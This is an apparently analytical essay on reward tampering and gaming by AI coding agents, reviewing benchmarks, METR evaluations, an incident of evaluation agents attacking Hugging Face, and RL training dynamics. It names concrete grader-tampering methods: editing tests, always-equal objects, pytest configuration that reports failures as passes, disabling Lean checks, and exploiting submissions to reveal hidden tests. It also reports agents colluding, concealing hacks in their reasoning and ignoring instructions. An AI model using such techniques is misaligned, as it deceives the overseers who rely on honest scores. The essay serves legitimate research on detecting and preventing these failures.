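Wrong tests are harder to fit into the model. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes a test that requires the exact wording of a message, including a typo, so an otherwise correct program fails if it spells the message correctly. Gabor and colleagues found that nine of their 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. In one of them, the expected output was so arbitrary that an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests. In such cases,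 Θₜ differs from Θ∗ before the agent acts, and editing the test could bring the two closer.

An edit that corrects the reward function is still tampering if the conditions forbid it. In the gridworld, an agent that steps once on each parameter tile sets both parameters to their intended values but still breaks the conditions. The designers want the correction to come through the user, because an agent that can repair its reward function can also damage it, and they cannot rely on the agent to tell a repair from damage.

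Gomez follows the same principle and counts a change to the test files as reward hacking even if the submitted solution is correct. Gabor and colleagues likewise counted a run in which Google's Gemini edited the test script before its last test run, although its solution also passed the original script. But when Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem, they recorded a milder kind of misbehaviour, because they thought it had probably learned to clean up test files it had created itself. Under the formal definition, deleting the file is tampering if the conditions protect it and the grader uses it, even if the agent was only tidying up and had no reward to gain.

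A strict condition works better if the agent has a legitimate way to get a bad test fixed. Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting suspected defects to an independent authority, which corresponds to the user tile in the gridworld. Many ordinary requests leave the condition unclear. A user who tells an agent to "get the test suite passing again" may expect it to update outdated tests, or may want every test left unchanged. The model can represent either wish but does not determine which one the user has.

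### When the submission runs inside the grader

A condition that protects particular files fails when the submitted code can change how the grader works. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, where the grader ran separately from the agent and rebuilt the project from scratch. The agent submitted only the proof file that the task asked for, but that file contained a setting that turned off the check the grader relied on, and an invalid proof received the full reward.

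The influence diagram can represent this. The code C now affects the reward in two ways:

- C → R, as the work under evaluation
- C → Θ → R, by changing the grader that evaluates it

The original model already allows the state at one step to influence the reward parameter at the next, so it can include the arrow from C to Θ if the modeller treats submission and grading as separate steps. The practical difficulty is that making the test files read-only leaves the route through the code open, and the designers cannot lock the code because the agent's job is to edit it.

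They can add the condition that submitted code must not change how the grader treats it. This settles the Lean case, but it can be hard to apply elsewhere. METR observed o3 returning an object that counted as equal to anything, so that the scoring function's comparison always succeeded, which is clearly tampering. But a date library may have good reason to define when two of its date objects are equal, for example when they express the same moment in different time zones. If a test compares such objects, the project's own code legitimately affects whether the test passes. Someone has to judge what a definition of equality means to tell whether it is sensible or dishonest, and a rule about which files the agent may edit cannot replace that judgment.

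Shared files create a second kind of overlap. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume for several of their remedies that the implemented reward function is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state. But a file that fixes the versions of a project's libraries may determine both how the tests run and how the finished program behaves for its users. An agent can then have a legitimate reason to change the file even if it has no interest in the score, and a guarantee that depends on privacy no longer applies.

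### The categories in *The Verification Horizon*

The Qwen Team's automated review of coding rollouts uses seven categories of behaviour. The team calls these behaviours hacking-susceptible because an agent might use each one to pass the grader without doing the intended debugging. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and how often the rollouts containing it passed. The pass rate for all rollouts was 59.99%. The last column applies the formal definitions to each category.

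| Behaviour | What it covers | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Formal category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository-history mining | Searching local history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | None |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changing tests, expected outputs or skips | 3.69% | 47.29% | Reward function tampering |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changing runner settings, time limits, test selection or library versions | 8.25% | 41.47% | Mostly reward function tampering |
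| Visible-test overfitting | Writing code for particular visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | Gaming |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | None by itself |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtaining the actual fix, for example from the original change request | 4.32% | 72.34% | None |
| External fix lookup | Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | None |

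"None" applies only if the intended reward depends on nothing but the finished code. If it also depends on how the agent worked, passing by copying a fix is gaming.

The Qwen Team groups the behaviours by where the opportunity comes from. The first five rows are leaks in the environment, such as a readable history or editable tests. In the last two, the agent actively seeks information elsewhere. This grouping helps an engineer decide whether to clean up the environment or monitor the agent, but it puts tampering and gaming together. It also separates two ways of copying a fix that the formal model treats alike.

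Evaluator-aware patching has no direct formal counterpart because it describes the agent's reasoning. In the team's example, an agent deciding whether to restore a test file considers whether the grader has replaced the project's tests. Depending on what the agent does next, the result could be tampering, gaming or a good patch.

The tampering categories also include borderline cases. The example of test-oracle tampering is an agent that adds a new test file to reproduce a bug, after acknowledging an instruction about leaving the tests alone. A new file changes Θₜ only if the grader runs it or it affects the tests the grader runs. The example of harness tampering is an agent that plans to skip certain tests on versions of a library that lack the feature under test. The team notes that reviewers have to distinguish such changes from legitimate compatibility handling. The shares in the table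 therefore measure suspicious behaviour, not all of which is tampering.

None of the seven categories is specifically about false inputs, but harness tampering would cover some of them because its definition includes changes to the execution environment. The two tampering categories would account for at most 11.94% of these rollouts, even if every flagged case were genuine. The review flagged visible-test overfitting in 30% of the rollouts.

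## When agents tamper during evaluations

In the formal model, an agent can gain from tampering only if its actions can affect the grader. It is more likely to tamper if it also knows how the grader scores its work and finds it difficult to earn a high score honestly. Evaluations of coding agents now cover all three conditions.

An evaluator runs a finished model and records a score, but the score does not change the model, so the agent receives no reward. Tampering during an evaluation is therefore limited evidence about Claim 1, which concerns an agent that maximises its observed reward. The tampering reflects a disposition the model already had, rather than a response to reward. A model may edit a test because training reinforced similar edits, because it has come to pursue high scores as a goal, or because it takes literally an instruction to make the tests pass.

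### A visible scoring function

A June 2025 METR study found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their graders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rate reached 100% of runs on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. METR's count of hacking included gaming as well as tampering.

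METR also tested whether asking the model not to cheat would reduce reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. The reward hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, both with and without "Please do not cheat" added. It was 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These percentages are consistent with as few as 20 runs per prompt, in which case the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs. The results give no sign that a short request solves the problem, but they aren't enough to rank the requests.

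A 100% hacking rate on tasks with a visible scorer doesn't show that visibility caused the hacking, since those tasks may differ from others in many ways. Running the same tasks with different levels of access to the scorer would be a better test.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) ran that comparison on tasks that cannot be passed honestly. It took algorithm problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and real software bugs from SWE-bench, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected value, while a "conflicting" change adds a test that contradicts an existing one. In the date-parsing task, a one-off change might make a test expect the wrong month, and a conflicting change would require the code to return two different dates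 for the same input.

The SWE-bench set excludes any altered task that the original fix or an empty patch could still pass, which left 349 tasks of each type. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks of each type were not checked this way. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes.

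GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

The agents used four methods. Two of them, editing the tests and returning objects that counted as equal to whatever the test expected, are reward function tampering. The other two, special-casing the test inputs and counting calls so that the same input gives different answers, are gaming. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats, while OpenAI's models used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. This implies that Opus 4.1 passed by editing tests in roughly 40% of its runs. The figure is approximate because Zhong and colleagues classified the methods across two agent setups, while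 Opus 4.1's 50% cheating rate comes from one of them.

Some of these edits were repairs. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected a scikit-learn test by reversing an incorrect assertion. Zhong and colleagues describe every pass as a violation of the specification, but here the agent violated the instruction to leave the tests alone, which is enough to make the edit tampering. The cheating rate counts both unauthorized repairs and edits that make a good test accept broken code, although they are different problems for a developer.

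The effects of restricting access matched the causal diagram. When the experimenters made the tests read-only and restored any altered tests before scoring, agents could no longer pass by editing them. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1. Special-casing and overloaded comparisons still worked, because they reach the reward through the code. Hiding the tests leaves that route open, but the agent can't see which inputs to special-case, and successful cheating fell to nearly zero. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, while making them read-only did not.

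Instructions also affected how often agents cheated, much more than in METR's table. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the loosest prompt told agents to pass all the tests without modifying them, and the strictest told them to stop if they found a flawed test. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

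In another variant, an agent could end the run by flagging the task for a human. This option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. An agent that cared only about passing the tests would not flag a task, because that gives up the chance of a pass. GPT-5's behaviour is easier to explain if it was trying to satisfy what it took to be the request, and cheated when the setup seemed to require a pass. These results can't rule out that it expected some further judge to approve of the flag.

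### Looking for the answer on hard tasks

Even when an agent can't edit anything, evaluators can see whether it looks for the answer instead of working it out. Copying a fix is not tampering, but it shows what an agent does when it gets stuck working honestly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three runs per task. The sandbox was read-only and had no network access, and its copy of the project's history ended at the task's starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline for eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families. OpenAI's models were incompatible with the test software, so the study did not test them.

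Gui sorted attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity. The lowest was searching for later commits, the next was searching Git's internal storage for deleted ones, and the highest was searching the rest of the disk for newer source code or hidden tests, or probing the sandbox. The study counted routine browsing of the history and fixes recalled from training as honest work. Nearly every model tried to find the answer, usually after starting honestly and getting stuck. No model did so when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright header or to add a file type to an image format, but seven of the eight did when the task was to fix a bug in LLVM's debugging output.

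Gui concludes that tampering attempts concentrate on the hardest problems. But the study measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between runs, and the reward varies little on tasks that agents always fail, so the measure identifies tasks at the edge of the models' ability. Harder tasks probably also produce longer runs, which give a reviewer more commands to flag. Some of the flagged commands may have been ordinary engineering, as Gui accepts for one task, a build failure on which even Opus 4.8 had inspected the installed packages.

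ImpossibleBench seems to contradict this finding, since agents there cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. But no ImpossibleBench task can be solved honestly, however easy the original was. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may have cheated less on the harder tasks because they had to understand more of the project before they could cheat. Rogero cites another benchmark, by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder variants.

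In a larger study, *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing network access stops agents from looking for the fix to a task. They ran three open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, and had three language models judge every run by majority vote. Human reviewers of one model's runs agreed with the judges on 87.8% of attempts. The agents tried to obtain the fix in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs with network access and in 58.7% to 91.0% without it. They succeeded less often without access, and one model's success rate fell from 79.2% of runs to 34.0%.

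Gui argues that such behaviour is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. The persistence of the attempts fits this explanation, but trying a route is the only way to find out whether it is closed, so an agent without that habit might also try. Testing the explanation would require comparing models trained with and without leaks, which neither study does.

Ludwig and colleagues' standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up the fix. When they added an instruction to construct the solution independently, attempts to look up the fix fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. In the formal model's terms, the standard prompt did not state the designers' intended conditions, and agents mostly kept to those conditions once the prompt included them. High lookup rates under the standard prompt are therefore weak evidence that an agent would defy a clear instruction,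 though agents still did so in roughly one run in ten.

Results for Opus 4.8 differ widely between studies. Gui found almost no cheating and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Rogero reports an audit in which the coding company Cursor judged that 63% of the model's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving a known solution. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor found that a stricter setup lowered the model's score from 91.16% to 82.03%. Cursor used public benchmarks whose fixes the agent could find, while the 20 tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* were private and exposed no answers. Good behavior on those tasks doesn't establish that the model would ignore an answer it could easily find.

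### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

By mid-2026, agents cheated often enough to make some capability measurements unusable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

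The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so every run on those tasks involved cheating. This is consistent with agents cheating where honest work is hard. No treatment works well because a run that ends in a cheat doesn't show whether the model could have finished the task honestly.

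Hiding the test suites in some of these tasks did not end the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. This is less reassuring than ImpossibleBench, where hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, and it suggests that hiding tests works only as long as the agent can't find a way to read them. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

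### The motive in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the attackers' most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Fewer were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

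The agents already had a general way to cheat on their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had clearly cheated. They lacked knowledge of the grader and spent much of their effort getting it. The collaboration began with an agent that had decided its own task had no legitimate solution.

These agents tried to find out how they were being scored, so keeping the scoring method secret may not be the simple fix that studies of visible scorers might suggest. The agents' written reasons may not fully explain their behaviour. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so some of this behaviour may have earned reward before the July evaluation.

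### Newer models

Developers now publish hacking rates for new models, usually on tests they designed themselves. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on impossible coding problems and impossible tasks in a graphical interface, each with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Model and task | No anti-hack prompt | Anti-hack prompt |
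|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better in every comparison. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the interface tasks when the prompt discouraged it, similar to the 95% result in METR's table. Its hacking rate also varies widely by task. Rogero quotes a METR finding that it attempted to hack in about 80% of its runs on early tasks from MirrorCode, a software benchmark.

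OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra on a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The test does not measure how often models edit their graders.

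Newer models do not consistently hack less. Cursor found larger gaps between its standard and strict setups for newer models, although OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero also cites SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, in which more capable models hacked less overall.

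Counting the runs in which an agent edits a test file can be a misleading measure of tampering, because some of these edits only lower the agent's score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes such a case in the benchmark's first version. The grader could not install its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test data, so it marked the run as failed. A total of 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed this way. A repaired grader failed none of them for this reason.

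## How reinforcement learning teaches tampering

Claim 1 concerns an agent that maximises its observed reward, but training only makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. A model can therefore learn to edit tests without aiming to maximise its observed reward. It can also fail to learn an edit that would raise its score if no rollout tries it.

### Convergence incentives and update incentives

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a learning algorithm encourages a behaviour. In their setting, a supervisor scores each action for overall desirability, including long-term consequences. They call this score approval.

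- An algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if its policies converge, with probability 1, to one that always takes an action with the highest approval.
- An algorithm has aligned update incentives if, in every state and at every step, the expected update does not lower the policy's expected approval.

A standard algorithm treats the feedback it receives as the reward. If tampering adds an offset to the feedback, the algorithm favours actions with the highest sum of true approval and expected offset. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to remove this effect under certain assumptions. The method collects feedback on proposed actions.

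To apply the definitions to the date-parsing task, we can treat a whole rollout as one action and use the intended reward in place of approval. A repair has an intended reward of 1 and no offset. Rewriting the three failing tests has an intended reward of 0 and an offset of 1. Both give an observed reward of 1, so training could just as well end with a policy that always rewrites the tests as with one that always repairs the function. Which policy a particular run reaches depends on the updates, and we can't predict it from convergence incentives because they don't account for exploration.

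### One update on the date-parsing task

Suppose the training program samples eight rollouts. Seven agents try to repair the function and fail, scoring 0, and one rewrites the tests and scores 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for coding models, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes its probability up or down:

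- mean = 1/8 = 0.125
- standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33
- advantage of the test edit = (1 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ 2.65
- advantage of each honest failure = (0 − 0.125)/0.33 ≈ −0.38

We can see the effect on behaviour by replacing the language model with a toy policy that has one adjustable number for each of three behaviours. The probability of each behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its number. With a step size of 1, each number changes by the average push from the eight rollouts, which raises the number for editing tests by 2.65/8 ≈ 0.33 and lowers the number for failing honestly by the same amount.

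| Behaviour | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 94% | 89.5% |
| Edits the tests | 5% | 9.2% |
| Repairs the function | 1% | 1.3% |

The starting probabilities are invented, and a real update is much smaller and changes millions of shared parameters. But the toy policy shows how reinforcing test edits once can make them more likely to be reinforced again. Before the update, a group of eight rollouts had a 34% chance of containing at least one test edit. Afterwards the chance is 54%. Repairs also become slightly more likely, although no rollout made one, because honest failure becomes less likely and the probabilities must sum to one.

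If all eight rollouts fail without editing the tests, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy, however much reward an edit would have earned. The same happens if all eight edit the tests, so this reward does not discourage editing once every rollout does it.

The advantage also depends on how many of the other rollouts pass. If m of the eight pass, each pass has an advantage of √((8 − m)/m). A test edit that is the only pass gets 2.65. If six honest repairs also pass, the edit and the repairs each get 0.38. Training therefore reinforces test editing most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve, which may help explain why evaluators find so much cheating on hard tasks.

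### Where the first edit comes from

A model that edits tests once in 10,000 rollouts would do so about four times in the 40,960 rollouts that Lu and colleagues used to train their small model. Four small updates may not be enough to make the behavior common, so whether training teaches tampering depends largely on what the model already knows and is inclined to try.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a grader vulnerable to it. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. But after fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used other exploits more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to.

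Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, deliberately supplied the knowledge. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. The grader ran pytest in a directory where the model could write files, which allowed three kinds of reward function tampering: ending the process early with a successful exit status, returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passes. A stricter grader that blocked all three also checked the results, but did not affect the reward.

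One version of the experiment described the tricks in the system prompt. The other used a prompt that did not mention hacking, but the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment. All four models learned to tamper in both versions. With the synthetic documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. All three tricks could earn the passing reward, so the differences are consistent with training amplifying whichever trick each model happened to try.

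This experiment does not show how often the same models would tamper on problems they could solve. In the prompted version, the pass rate under the strict grader stayed near zero, so there were almost no honest solutions to reinforce. The strict grader also missed some gaming. In the synthetic-document version, the Qwen models passed it on some problems, but mainly by hard-coding answers to the test cases.

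Too little exploration can also prevent a model from learning the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned DeepMind's safety gridworlds into text games and first tested four existing models on them without further training. In one game about watering tomatoes, an agent can exploit its observation channel to make the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41 in this game. The prompt did not explain the goal or the reward, so this gap alone is weak evidence that the model was pursuing reward.

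A good score can be misleading for the same reason. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect. When the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the tile.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the games' observed rewards. These rewards rose, but the hidden scores did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. This still happened with larger models, finer assignment of credit to individual actions, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a training term that rewarded more varied actions. Most of these games test for gaming or other safety problems rather than tampering, but the exploration problem would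 be the same for a coding agent that finds a way to edit the test before it finds a way to repair the code.

### When edits outgrow repairs

Training can begin with both honest and dishonest successes and end up favouring one kind. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when the dishonest ones become more likely. They assume a fixed, imperfect grader that accepts every correct answer, and they model training as smooth gradient ascent on expected reward instead of a series of noisy updates. They define "hacks" as wrong answers that the grader accepts. A test edit fits this definition if each rollout starts from a fresh copy of the project, because the same rule then turns every finished project into a score.

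Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each of three groups, hacks (H), correct answers (G) and rejected answers (N), let s be the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability. It points in the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

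Moya and colleagues call the left-hand term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. They call the other term hack bias. It is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same, because hacks contribute more to the next update when they make up more of the accepted answers.

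For the toy policy, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows if q is more than one half, that is, if the model already edits more often than it repairs. With the starting probabilities of 5% for edits and 1% for repairs, q is 0.83 and the share grows. If the two probabilities were swapped, q would be 0.17 and the share would shrink. A real network doesn't have a separate parameter for each behaviour, so its leakage could be positive. For example, a habit of reading test files closely could help a model repair code and help it even more to edit the tests.

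The number of correct answers can rise at first even as the hacked share grows. The toy policy starts with 5% edits and 1% repairs. Its repairs rise to about 3% of rollouts, then begin to fall once edits make up a little over half of all rollouts. The observed reward rises throughout. Moya and colleagues give the general condition for reward to rise while correctness falls: the shift towards hacks among accepted answers must reduce correctness by more than the increase in accepted answers raises it. In their experiment with a language model, the grader's reward rose while correctness declined.

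They also prove that a monitor with only the training record has to guess whether some of the accepted answers are hacks. The prompts, answers, scores and gradients are the same whether or not all the accepted answers are correct, because the calculation doesn't use correctness. Limiting how much each update changes the model also isn't guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers.

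These results are less discouraging for test edits. The proofs allow for any accepted answer to be wrong, but a designer who has forbidden changes to the test file can identify forbidden edits if the record includes the agent's file changes. Gaming is harder to identify, since someone has to judge whether the code does what the task requires. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates, which reversed the decline in their language-model experiment.

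### Do trained models seek reward?

The toy policy learns to edit tests without any representation of reward. Researchers disagree about whether large models trained in a similar way learn to pursue reward itself. The answer affects how a model will behave with an unfamiliar grader, where no particular edit has earned reward before.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not assume a trained agent tries to get reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. GRPO is one of these methods.

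Turner's example is a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because none of the tendencies that training strengthened involve it. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that care about reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it as a goal.

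Proofs that an algorithm will find the reward-maximising policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner argues that a real agent won't, and that a sufficiently reflective one would avoid experiences it expected to change its goals. This is the same exploration gap as in the group of eight failures. He accepts that an agent that hits the reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, so he proposes keeping the button out of reach. His argument is weaker for coding agents, because developers often leave the test file within reach from the first rollout.

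*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the opposing argument, which requires a few assumptions. It considers a different kind of agent, an idealised one that plans in an unknown environment and has to learn its goal from what it observes. When the agent receives a large reward, it can suppose that the reward was for some fact about the world, or that the designers wanted the reward itself to be sent. No observation can rule out the second explanation.

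In the date-parsing task, a score of 1 could matter because it shows that the function works or because the score itself is the goal. Both explanations fit equally well as long as the agent earns its scores by repairing code. If the agent rewrites the tests and still scores 1, it has more reason to believe that the score is the goal. An agent that takes this explanation seriously has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

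The two arguments are compatible, because Turner describes an update rule while Cohen and colleagues describe a planner. They conflict only if policy-gradient training turns a language model into something close to that planner. A commenter in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* thinks it can, because a network trained by a simple rule may learn its own learning algorithm, and that algorithm may pursue reward even though the training rule only reinforces past behaviour.

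Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed models trained on text before reinforcement learning. In a later essay on reward hacking in 2025-era models, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, because these models already have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. He still denies that most reported hacks are evidence of reward optimization. A model that hard-codes the expected answers has found an unintended solution, but it may have done so without having reward as its goal.

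Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure the motive directly. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a Python construction, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops; the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used list comprehensions to measure how far the model follows the grader over the other authority.

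Højmark and colleagues applied this test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The models sided with the grader more often as the run went on, while their preferences among the other authorities changed little. In another test, a model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

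These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens habits tied to particular tasks. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it tries to satisfy the grader as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may always add skip markers to difficult tests out of habit, while a strongly reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score well.

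### From rewarded cheating to other misbehaviour

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment, tested whether a model rewarded for mild forms of cheating would go on to edit its own reward function. The researchers trained the model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. The first rewarded agreement with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The final environment, which they used only for testing, gave the model access to what looked like its own training code.

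The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the edits substantially but did not eliminate them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in training and given them a hidden scratchpad to plan in.

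The difference between the two models is too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is disputed. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic who had read the counted samples described most of them as benign. The reward function did nothing except return −10, and the model typically noticed, correctly, that this looked wrong and often explained its change to the user. The critic added that the file could not have been part of a working training program, so the environment was confusing as well as artificial.

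One of the paper's authors replied that the edits were objectionable even when well meant, because the user had only asked how many training steps had run. He agreed that the paper should have explained that some samples looked benign, and said the next draft would.

The author has a point, because in the formal model a good motive doesn't excuse an edit that breaks the intended conditions. But if the file had no effect on the model's reward, editing it was not reward tampering. The experiment shows that training on one kind of misbehaviour can make a different kind more common. The 0.14% figure is not a usable estimate of how often a model would deliberately take control of a real reward function.

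MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) worked with more realistic coding tasks. As Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, MacDiarmid's team found that models that learned to hack Anthropic's production training environments also became misaligned on tasks unrelated to coding. Hu and colleagues borrowed three tampering methods from this experiment, along with two ways of telling the model about them. They report that MacDiarmid's team also saw misaligned reasoning followed by answers that looked safe, so a developer who read only the answers could miss the change.

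MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model in its training prompts that hacking the grader was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the hacking generalised less to other kinds of misbehaviour.

Inoculation prompting can be read as a change to the intended conditions. If the prompt permits test edits, an edit during training no longer breaks a condition, so it no longer counts as tampering. The arrows in the diagram, the observed reward, and the advantages of 2.65 and −0.38 in the group of eight all stay the same, but the update now reinforces doing something the user allowed instead of breaking a rule to get a score. The remedy therefore does not ensure that the agent will leave its tests alone, and the designers still have to restore the prohibition when they deploy the model and hope that it holds.

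Hu and colleagues' results show why a designer might accept this trade. They tried five versions of the system prompt, from one that requested hacking to one that prohibited it. The prohibition delayed and reduced hacking, but did not prevent it as long as the grader rewarded it. Under prompts that discouraged hacking, the models often left the hack out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

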